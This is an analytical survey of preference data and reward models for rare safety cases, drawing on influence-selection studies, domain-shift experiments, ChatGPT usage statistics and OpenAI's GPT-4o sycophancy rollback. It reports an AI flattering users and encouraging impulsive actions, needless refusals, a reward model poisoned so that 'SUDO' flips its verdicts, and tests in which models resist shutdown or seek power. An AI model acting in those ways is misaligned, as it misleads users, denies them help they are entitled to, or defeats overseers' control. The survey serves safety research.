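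If the two answers in a crisis pair were equally full, the pair would train only caution and have an influence score of zero. Selecting the top pairs would still drop it. Truncated influence would probably keep it, along with pairs the model has already learned, which also score near zero. LossDiff-IRM might remove it anyway, because the model has not yet learned to prefer the cautious answer and the pair's implicit margin could therefore be among the lowest.

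Margin selection has the same weakness. Deng and colleagues exclude pairs with negative margins, which removes many wrong labels but also removes correct ones wherever the existing model is wrong. The reward model in the example gives the first crisis pair a margin of −1.10, so this rule would exclude it. By contrast, the SynPref-40M team searched for pairs similar to those their reward model got wrong.

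Developers can also set a separate threshold for safety data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used a judge model to score several answers to each prompt, then paired the best with the worst for DPO. For helpfulness, scored from 1 to 10, it required a gap of at least 2 points and a best score above 6. For safety, it required a gap of at least 1 and a best score above 3. The safety scores may be on a different scale, so the safety filter is not necessarily looser.

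### Target samples built for safety

A developer could also build a separate target sample for crises, since 50 pairs were enough in the experiments on biased labels. In the example, a target sample of only crisis pairs would give the crisis pair a score of +1.125 and the ordinary pair −0.1875. The developer would then have to combine two contradictory rankings, and would again have to decide how much crises should count.

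Recent work on influence has built such targets mainly for fine-tuned language models rather than reward models. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses a small set of safety prompts to choose training data for a guardrail model, which detects risky behaviour by AI agents. Its selection method comes from *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name. The method gives a target example more weight if the model already tends towards the desired response. This reduces the effect of noisy examples, but also gives less weight to dangers the model does not yet detect.

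Other studies look for the training examples that cause bad behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers removed the most or least influential examples and retrained with 12 combinations of random starting points and data orders. Their baseline was WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses, which labelled the misaligned training examples unsafe. Its probabilities also helped to distinguish among those examples. If developers have already identified a danger, a classifier like this may find the relevant data with less computation.

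Influence may have a greater advantage when the bad behaviour looks unlike the data that caused it. In *Concept Influence* (2026), removing small subsets of influential examples reliably reduced misalignment, and gradient-based methods did best when the test situations differed most from the training data. Standard influence scores often favoured examples with similar wording, so the researchers measured influence on a concept inside the model instead of on a particular output. The top-ranked examples were then closer in meaning to the behaviour studied.

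## Experiments on rare and unfamiliar cases

Several studies have measured how much accuracy reward models lose on inputs unlike their training pairs. There is less evidence on rare safety cases, and much of it concerns policies rather than reward models.

### Accuracy away from the training data

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, used translation to test the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. Their reward model was trained on English summaries, and they translated the test prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

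| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

New responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and new prompts by only 2.0. The smaller drop may not mean that the model handles new prompts well. When the researchers replaced more and more words at random, even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected, so the model was probably judging many summaries with little regard to the text they summarised. Such a reward model would do badly when the prompt makes an answer dangerous, for example when the answer recommends a painkiller to someone with liver disease.

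The model was also overconfident on slightly altered responses, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the overall level of the two scores. By this measure, a translated response looked more unfamiliar than an original one 73% of the time, and a translated prompt 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method is therefore a weak detector, perhaps because training does not fix the overall level of the scores.

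*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* covers more data. It reports tests of reward models trained from three language models on three datasets, with each reward model tested on its own dataset and on five others. Average accuracy on the other datasets was 3 to 14 points lower, with a mean drop of about 10. Some datasets are harder than others, so it is fairer to compare different training sets on the same test. The table does this for the smallest model, which has two billion parameters. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models.

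| Training set | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% | 37.7% |

On the first two tests, training on a different dataset lowered scores by 11 to 16 points. On Chatbot Arena, however, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Arena's own pairs. The Arena set has only about 22,000 pairs, far fewer than UltraFeedback, so a larger dataset can apparently make up for a mismatch.

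The most worrying results are on safety. The model trained on real users' conversations and votes was right 90% of the time on easy chat questions but only 38% of the time on safety, which is worse than guessing. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which deliberately includes many harmlessness comparisons, was right 74% of the time on safety. This is consistent with the concern that reward models trained on data resembling ordinary use learn the wrong preferences about dangerous requests.

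This comparison does not cleanly test whether the model had too few examples of rare cases, because the datasets also differ in size, responses and labels. A score below chance suggests that the model learned an opposite preference, not that it lacked examples. Arena's users may have voted against refusals, in which case adding more safety prompts judged by the same voters would make the problem worse.

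### Preference tuning in a new domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, evaluated the trained policies rather than reward-model accuracy. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Reddit summaries and tested it on news. The table shows how often GPT-5 nano preferred the policy's summary to the reference. In the synthetic pairs, the preferred summary was written by a stronger "teacher" model, and the rejected one was the dataset's original summary.

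| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| DPO, original Reddit pairs | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| DPO, synthetic Reddit pairs | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| DPO, synthetic news pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The base model already had a gap of 29 points, so the 32-point gap in the second row is not by itself evidence of a severe failure to generalise. The researchers also report a gap of only 3.8 points for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. GRPO's win rate on news was 58.8%, almost the same as DPO's, so its gap is smaller because it scored lower on Reddit.

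The synthetic pairs give unusually direct evidence for matching. The teacher's Reddit summaries raised the news win rate by 4.8 points, and having the same teacher summarize news articles instead added another 15.6, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from the domain rather than the teacher's quality. Training on one-tenth of the synthetic news pairs worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 77.1%. But the policy also copied the teacher's stock phrasing. About 10% of its summaries followed a pattern that opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the reference summaries.

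In a second test, models trained only on engineering questions lost three to four points on cooking questions when the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the subject. Without that instruction, the change of subject appeared to do little harm, so a general-purpose judge can miss this kind of mismatch.

The third test used PKU-SafeRLHF, with pairs about cybercrime for training and prompts about violence for testing. The safety score is the percentage of responses that an automatic moderation system did not flag. GRPO with a reward model trained on the cybercrime pairs raised Llama's score from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence.

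Karouzos and colleagues conclude from similar results with supervised fine-tuning that refusals learned from cybercrime do not transfer to violence. But Llama had learned very little about cybercrime, which seems a likelier explanation. With OLMo 3 7B and KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, scores rose from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence. Safe behaviour can therefore carry over to a kind of harm that the training data leave out, at least when it is fairly similar to the kind they include.

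Synthetic pairs raised most of Llama's safety scores above 95%. But a policy that refused every request would score 100%, so these scores don't measure needless refusals.

### Searching for a reward model's own failures

Developers can look for unfamiliar responses instead of waiting for the policy to find them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduce REFORM, which uses the reward model to generate responses that it misjudges:

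1. Train one policy to write responses of the preferred kind and another, on reversed labels, to write responses of the rejected kind.
2. At each token, take the first policy's five likeliest continuations and choose the one that most lowers the reward model's score, subject to a term for fluency. With the second policy, choose the one that most raises it.
3. Keep a good response if it scores below the original rejected one, and a bad response if it scores above the original preferred one.
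4. Add these responses to the data with the intended labels and retrain the reward model from scratch.

They applied this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. The main reward models used Mistral 7B and were trained on HH-RLHF or BeaverTails, another safety dataset.

The robustness test used Llama 3 70B to pad the responses, capitalise or misspell harmful words, or repeat harmful phrases. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary reward models. They also beat RRM, which expands the data eightfold, whereas REFORM adds only about 10%. Capitalisation was a partial exception.

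Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so both drops could be due to chance. The order of training had a much larger effect. The new pairs helped only when mixed with ordinary pairs. When the researchers instead trained the finished BeaverTails model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

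The labels on the new pairs are less certain than the procedure implies, because they depend on which policy wrote the response. One user asked what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The reward model gave 3.2 to an answer suggesting glitter, 0.7 to one suggesting cat litter and crushed vitamins, and −3.6 to a rambling refusal. REFORM treats the refusal as a good answer that the model underrates, but many people would call it needless. The metric used to evaluate the final policies can't show which view is right, because it gives a complete refusal the best possible score.

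REFORM also starts its search from the wrong pairs for finding rare cases. A crisis pair that the reward model gets badly wrong has a high loss, so it would not be among the 5% that the search starts from. The method therefore finds strange wordings of familiar cases.

### Judgements that change with the wording

Reward models with excellent safety scores can still be fragile. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests four such models on 2,312 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. For each pair that a model ranked correctly, the researchers found the five tokens in each response that most affected its score and had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. In a separate test, they added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.

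| Reward model | Correct at first | Flipped by rewording | Flipped by added phrases | RewardBench 2 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | 95.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | 92.0% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | 35.1% |
| Poisoned 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 71.8% |

The first Skywork model was right on 95% of the benchmark's safety questions, yet rewording reversed 41% of its correct verdicts on the HH-RLHF pairs. The rewordings came from a search for worst cases, so this figure doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording would cause errors. The added phrases are a less convincing test, because a reader might reasonably mark down an answer that warns it may be misleading. Other researchers had contaminated the fourth model's training data so that the word "SUDO" would reverse its preferences, and adding that word reversed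 92.5% of its correct verdicts.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes Beaver as safety-trained and concludes that safety training does not remove the problem. Beaver may be weak evidence for that conclusion, because its developers trained separate models for helpfulness and harm, and this one appears to be the helpfulness model. That would explain its low safety score.

The researchers then tried to repair the models without retraining them. They used a sparse autoencoder to re-express each model's internal activity as 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. One repair suppressed the 200 features whose activity rose most on altered inputs. Another used all the features to learn a correction to the score. The table shows the results for the Qwen model after rewording.

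| Measure | No repair | Suppressed features | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped verdicts recovered | 0% | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| RewardBench 2 safety | 92.0% | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| RewardBench 2 factuality | 76.6% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| RewardBench 2 maths | 73.2% | 37.2% | 74.9% |

Suppressing features recovered more verdicts but made the model much worse at judging facts and maths. Its safety score still rose slightly, so developers who tracked only that score would have missed the damage.

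### The proposal to strengthen rare-case circuits

Liu proposes Circuit-Aware Reward Training (CART), which would first look for groups of neurons in the reward model that respond more to rare inputs than to common ones, and confirm their role by changing their activity. It would then score each group, or "circuit", as more vulnerable if the circuit behaves inconsistently, if small changes in its activity greatly affect the reward, or if it responds to only a small part of the rare inputs. Training would add examples that activate the vulnerable circuits, penalise erratic activity in them and gradually raise the weight on rare examples.

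CART is still untested, but the study of unstable preferences offers some indirect encouragement. In that study, reworded inputs activated features that were rarely active on ordinary inputs. A classifier using those features identified pairs whose verdicts flipped with 95% accuracy for the Llama-based Skywork model, but only 73% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o. However, rewording an input does not make its topic rare. CART also needs a collection of rare examples before it can look for their circuits, so it could not find a danger that nobody has identified. Its formulas also fit the model to target scores, which preference pairs do not supply.

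### How much safety data to include

Several experiments vary the amount of safety data and count both harmful answers and needless refusals. They mostly fine-tune language models on example answers, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy.

In earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues (2023), cited in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), about 5% refusal examples was often enough for safe answers to roughly 95% of toxic prompts. Larger shares have drawbacks. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers varied the safety share while fine-tuning three models on maths problems, and safer models generally refused more harmless requests. In some cases, extra safety data even made harmful answers more common. The researchers suggest that the models overfitted to the few kinds of risk the examples covered.

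*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. The last of these refusals stopped only after the developers added more helpful examples, including extra copies of ones about crises.

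The share of general data seemed to explain the result, so the developers tested it separately. They trained six versions with 10% to 60% general data and kept everything else fixed. The versions needlessly refused 5.4% to 21.2% of 184 prompts, with no steady trend as the share increased. The developers did only one run at each share, so much of this spread could be variation between runs, but the experiment doesn't support a single best percentage.

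The content of the harmless examples may matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the phrases that a model associates with refusal and builds harmless requests around them. 248 such examples gave a better balance between safety and needless refusals than about 22,000 general ones.

The wording of the refusals also matters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two kinds of DPO pair for unsafe requests. Training on preferred refusals written by people made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. When the model wrote the preferred refusals itself, after being instructed to refuse, it learned to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. The human-written refusals were improbable under the model, so this result is also evidence for matching responses to the policy, even for rare requests.

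### Selecting for variety

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, leave the safety share open and select pairs that teach different things. They subtract a model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, which gives each pair a direction. Their method then looks for a set of pairs with large features that point in different directions. For two pairs, the quantity it tries to maximise is roughly:

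(size of first)² × (size of second)² × (1 − similarity²)

Suppose the set already contains an ordinary pair of size 1. Adding a second ordinary pair of size 2 with a similarity of 0.99 gives 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. Adding a crisis pair of size 1 with a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99, so the crisis pair scores much higher. The calculation doesn't include frequency, so a rare case isn't penalized for being rare.

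A second step could undo the advantage. To avoid noisy outliers, the method shrinks features that are unusual within their own source dataset. A pair three standard deviations from that dataset's average would have those features multiplied by e^−4.5, or 0.011. If all the crisis pair's features were of this kind, its value would fall from 0.99 to about 0.0001, below that of the ordinary pair. Crisis pairs would probably keep their value in a dataset of their own, but not as a small minority in a general one. SelectiveRM's removal of outliers has the same weakness.

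The researchers chose 30,000 of 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets and trained two language models on them. They report that training on this subset produced most of the safety gains of training on the full data, on tests that included four sets of jailbreaks. This is good evidence that safety datasets contain a lot of repetition. The results do not show how well the models handled rare kinds of harm, because an average score on a jailbreak test can hide failures on rare cases.

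### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What developers must supply | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | A list of cases and a number of pairs for each | Cases missing from the list |
| Separate safety reward model | Safety labels and a rule for combining two scores | Harmless answers that the safety model misjudges |
| Group-robust training | A group for every pair | Groups with noisy labels or very few pairs |
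| Failure search | A trained reward model and reliable labels for what the search finds | Cases far from any starting pair |

Quotas are the easiest to adopt, and some developers already balance their data in a similar way. The reward model data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) include harmful prompts where the safe answer is preferred and harmless prompts where a refusal is rejected. *Command A* (2025) divides its safety data into a part that teaches refusal and a part that teaches helpfulness, to adjust each separately. It reports that preference tuning was crucial for limiting needless refusals but less efficient than supervised fine-tuning at making the model safer. A quota for crises should therefore set the mix of refusals and helpful answers as well as the number of pairs.

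Training a separate safety reward model keeps ordinary pairs from outweighing rare ones. But the model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained only on harmlessness judged helpfulness no better than chance, so developers would still need to combine it with a helpfulness model. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −4 for safety, while a refusal scores 0 and 1. If the scores are added, the dangerous answer wins by 2 to 1. Rejecting every answer with a negative safety score would prevent this, but it would also block any harmless answer to which the safety model wrongly gives a negative score.

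Group-robust training commonly multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss) after every step, where η is a fixed step size, and then rescales the weights. This shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss. In the earlier example, the losses were 0.4 on chat, 0.6 on coding and 1.0 on crises. Starting from equal weights with η = 1, one step gives chat 25% of the weight, coding 30% and crises 45%.

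The method can give a group too much weight or too little. If annotators split evenly on every pair in a group, that group's loss cannot fall below ln 2 = 0.69, so the group may keep gaining weight even though there is nothing more to learn from it. If a group has only five pairs, a large network can memorise them, and the group's weight falls even though the model may still fail on the next crisis. Measuring each group's loss on held-out pairs would help with memorisation but requires more rare pairs.

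None of these studies compares a remedy with a reward model trained on pairs that match the deployment distribution. They compare against the original dataset, random subsets, or other ways of selecting and augmenting data. The central worry, that matching typical use makes a reward model worse on rare dangerous cases, is therefore still an inference from the theory and from indirect results such as the Chatbot Arena model's safety score.

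A direct test would draw two training sets of equal size from one pool, one matching the deployment distribution and one with a quota for crisis conversations. It would then compare the resulting reward models on crisis pairs that neither was trained on. Reliably distinguishing 80% accuracy from 90% would take roughly 200 such pairs. If crises make up 0.05% of use, finding that many would require a random sample of about 400,000 conversations.

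## Evidence from deployed assistants

The largest published analyses of assistant traffic cover ChatGPT. They estimate how often people make common kinds of requests, and OpenAI has also published figures for a few rare and serious ones.

### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them. OpenAI has released newer figures from a million messages a month, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The table shows each topic's percentage of messages.

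| Topic | July 2024, 2025 paper | Mid-2025, 2025 paper | July 2024, 2026 release | September 2026, 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29 | 29 | 26.1 | 28.1 |
| Writing | 36 | 24 | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| Seeking information | 14 | 24 | – | about 20 |
| Technical help | 12 | 5 | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Images and other media | 2 | 7 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

The share of messages related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the period of the newer release. Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) shows a smaller rise in information seeking than the earlier data. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) explains that the two series don't fit together exactly because OpenAI restated the earlier months, so a difference of a few points between them may come from the measurement.

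The open preference datasets look quite different from this traffic. Coding makes up 32.7% of SynPref-40M, but Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concern programming. A developer matching SynPref-40M to ChatGPT would weight each coding pair at about 0.13. For Claude, the weight might be close to one, since the same paper cites a 33% share for coding in Claude's work-related conversations. These weights are rough because the categories differ between studies, but they show that no single mix would suit both assistants.

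Language is a larger mismatch. Over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), while over 95% of SynPref-40M is in English. If non-English data made up half of the target distribution but 5% of the pool, each non-English pair would need a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would be about 19% of the pool.

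Broad topics can also hide the requests where mistakes do the most harm. OpenAI's "practical guidance" includes health questions along with tutoring and household advice. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analyses 3.4 million conversations from a panel of US volunteers, reports that one conversation in ten is mainly about health and medicine. Weighting data by OpenAI's seven topics would give a question about a medication dose the same weight as one about a leaking tap.

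### How often crises occur

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of serious conversation. The table converts them into expected numbers, using the 2.627 billion messages a day that Chatterji and colleagues report for June 2025.

| Possible sign of | Users in a week | Messages | Expected in 10,000 messages | Expected in a day |
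|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 5 | 1.3 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1 | 260,000 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 3 | 790,000 |

The 0.05% figure for suicidal signs matches the share assumed for crises in the earlier examples. Signs of psychosis or mania are rarer, and a random sample of 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of including none. One message can count in more than one row. In the first row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs.

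ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to an OpenAI executive quoted in Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The daily numbers are therefore probably higher now, unless the rates have fallen.

The rates are uncertain because a detector for something so rare can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a detector catches 90% of messages with suicidal signs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In 10,000 messages, it would flag an average of 4.5 of the five real cases and about 10 other messages. A developer who counted the flags would estimate a share of 0.145%, almost three times the true 0.05%, and the importance weight would be too high by the same factor. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

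Finding 1,000 messages with signs of psychosis or mania would require randomly sampling about 10 million. OpenAI therefore tests its models on both real usage and a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of the three areas, chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers.

An update to GPT-5 in October 2025 raised the share of acceptable answers from 77% to 91% on the suicide test, from 27% to 92% on the mental health test and from 50% to 97% on the reliance test. Some of this improvement may come from how OpenAI chose the cases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built the mental health and reliance tests around cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally, so a new model could score higher simply by making different mistakes. However, OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65% to 80% in real traffic. This is good evidence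 that concentrated work on rare cases can help, but OpenAI does not attribute the improvement to any particular mix of preference pairs.

Expert labels don't settle every case either. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

Some danger also can't be seen in a single message. OpenAI says that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". Its safeguards have been less reliable in long conversations, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. For example, ChatGPT may suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but respond badly many messages later. A reward model trained on short prompts could fail to learn to judge those later answers, even if the prompts matched the topics of real use perfectly.

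### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

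The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes like these can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still leads by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points. If the developer instead halves the weight on the primary signal, the frank answer leads by 0.5. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

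OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the users' response. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both measured whether people liked the answers.

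Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and user trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It planned to change the training by collecting feedback differently and giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

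The episode is good evidence that feedback from deployment can reward the wrong thing. The ratings came from real users responding to real answers, so matching the prompts more closely would not have fixed the problem. Influence scores might have flagged the ratings that favoured flattery, but only if the target sample's annotators had preferred the less flattering answers.

OpenAI's sycophancy episode is much weaker evidence about matching prompts, because OpenAI has not published a comparison that changed only the prompt mix or one that changed only the user ratings. In an early assessment, the company described the ratings as "likely" to have amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The model might have been less sycophantic if careful annotators had judged responses to the same prompts, instead of users giving their immediate reactions.

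User feedback may also contain few examples of bad answers to personal messages. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to label interactions as good or bad based on whether the user seemed satisfied in their next message. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, which includes small talk and talk about relationships, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help. Users can often tell when code fails, but they may be pleased with bad personal advice for weeks.

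### What OpenAI discloses about training on real use

OpenAI confirms that it trains models on user ratings, but it is less clear whether its reward models use prompts from real traffic. According to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), OpenAI can train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, but does not train on business conversations by default. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* also mentions the right to opt out. These policies allow OpenAI to build preference pairs from users' prompts, but they do not establish that it does so, or that it tries to match how often different kinds of prompts occur.

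### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can try to predict rare failures before they appear in a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, developed a method that works in three steps:

1. Take a sample of queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular bad behaviour.
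2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p). For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

Under this model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries each have at least a 0.0045% probability of causing a failure (−log p = 10), and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least a 0.67% probability (−log p = 5). The factor is then two, so the probability would be at least 8% for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 (−log p = 2.5) and at least 29% for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000 (−log p = 1.25). A developer who had never seen the model fail on 1,000 queries could therefore predict that it would often fail on at least one query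 in a larger set.

The main experiments tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 or more, and compared their method with a simpler one that assumes a log-normal distribution. The table converts the methods' average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last two rows are for samples of 1,000.

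| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 20 | 320 |

A minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the factor-of-50 error, since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of 10. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword from the instructions. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

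Jones and colleagues also tested whether different system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, would lead the model to seek power or resist being shut down. Their forecasts of how many prompts would do so were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the log-normal method. The tests used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model acts in practice.

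Developers choosing preference data would mainly use the method to find which known dangers need extra pairs before they cause harm. They must still name the behaviour in advance. The researchers also generated the misuse queries by telling a model to ask for instructions, so the experiments forecast rare responses to a known kind of request, not rare kinds of request.

The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. The researchers tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the sample, but a day of ChatGPT traffic has more than two million times as many queries as a sample of 1,000.

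### Why usage logs are an uncertain target

Even complete logs would describe only past use, and use changes quickly. Technical help made up 13.5% of messages in July 2024 and 4.6% in September 2026, so a reward model matched to July 2024 would give technical help almost three times its September 2026 share. Some changes are seasonal, as when the Rutgers panel's questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break.

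Users also change what they ask in response to the assistant itself. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Image requests jumped in April 2025 after ChatGPT gained new image tools. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A better reward model could change the distribution it was trained to match, because people bring more problems of a given kind to an assistant that handles them well. People looking for harmful answers also adapt, by trying new wordings when the old ones fail.

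The target also depends on whether the developer counts messages, conversations or people. If one person sends 200 messages and 50 others send two each, that person is 2% of the users but sends 67% of the messages, so a random sample of messages would mostly reflect what that person wants. This affects which values the reward model learns as well as which topics it covers, especially if the users also supply the labels. OpenAI found that sampling messages directly, instead of taking one from each conversation, changed the shares it reported.

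The samples leave out many people. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of training, users who said they were under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. For *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI also excluded business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, and warns that the data therefore probably understate business and technical use.

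These exclusions could matter most for rare cases. People may be more likely to delete a conversation about suicide than one about a recipe, and banned accounts may include many of the most dangerous requests. Suppose crisis messages make up 0.05% of all messages, and the logs are missing half of them but only 10% of other messages. Crisis messages would then make up only 0.028% of the logs. Weighting cannot correct this unless the developer knows how much is missing.

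Outside researchers see even less. Rijo reports that, to protect privacy, OpenAI adds random noise to its published figures and withholds any category with 100 or fewer messages. If signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of a million messages, that category would contain 100 messages, right at the limit.

An agent carries out a task in many steps, and its own actions determine much of what it sees next, such as the error message after a failed command or the web page behind a link. A new agent that makes different choices will reach situations that no earlier agent's log contains, so developers would have to run the new agent in a test environment and collect judgements of what it does there.
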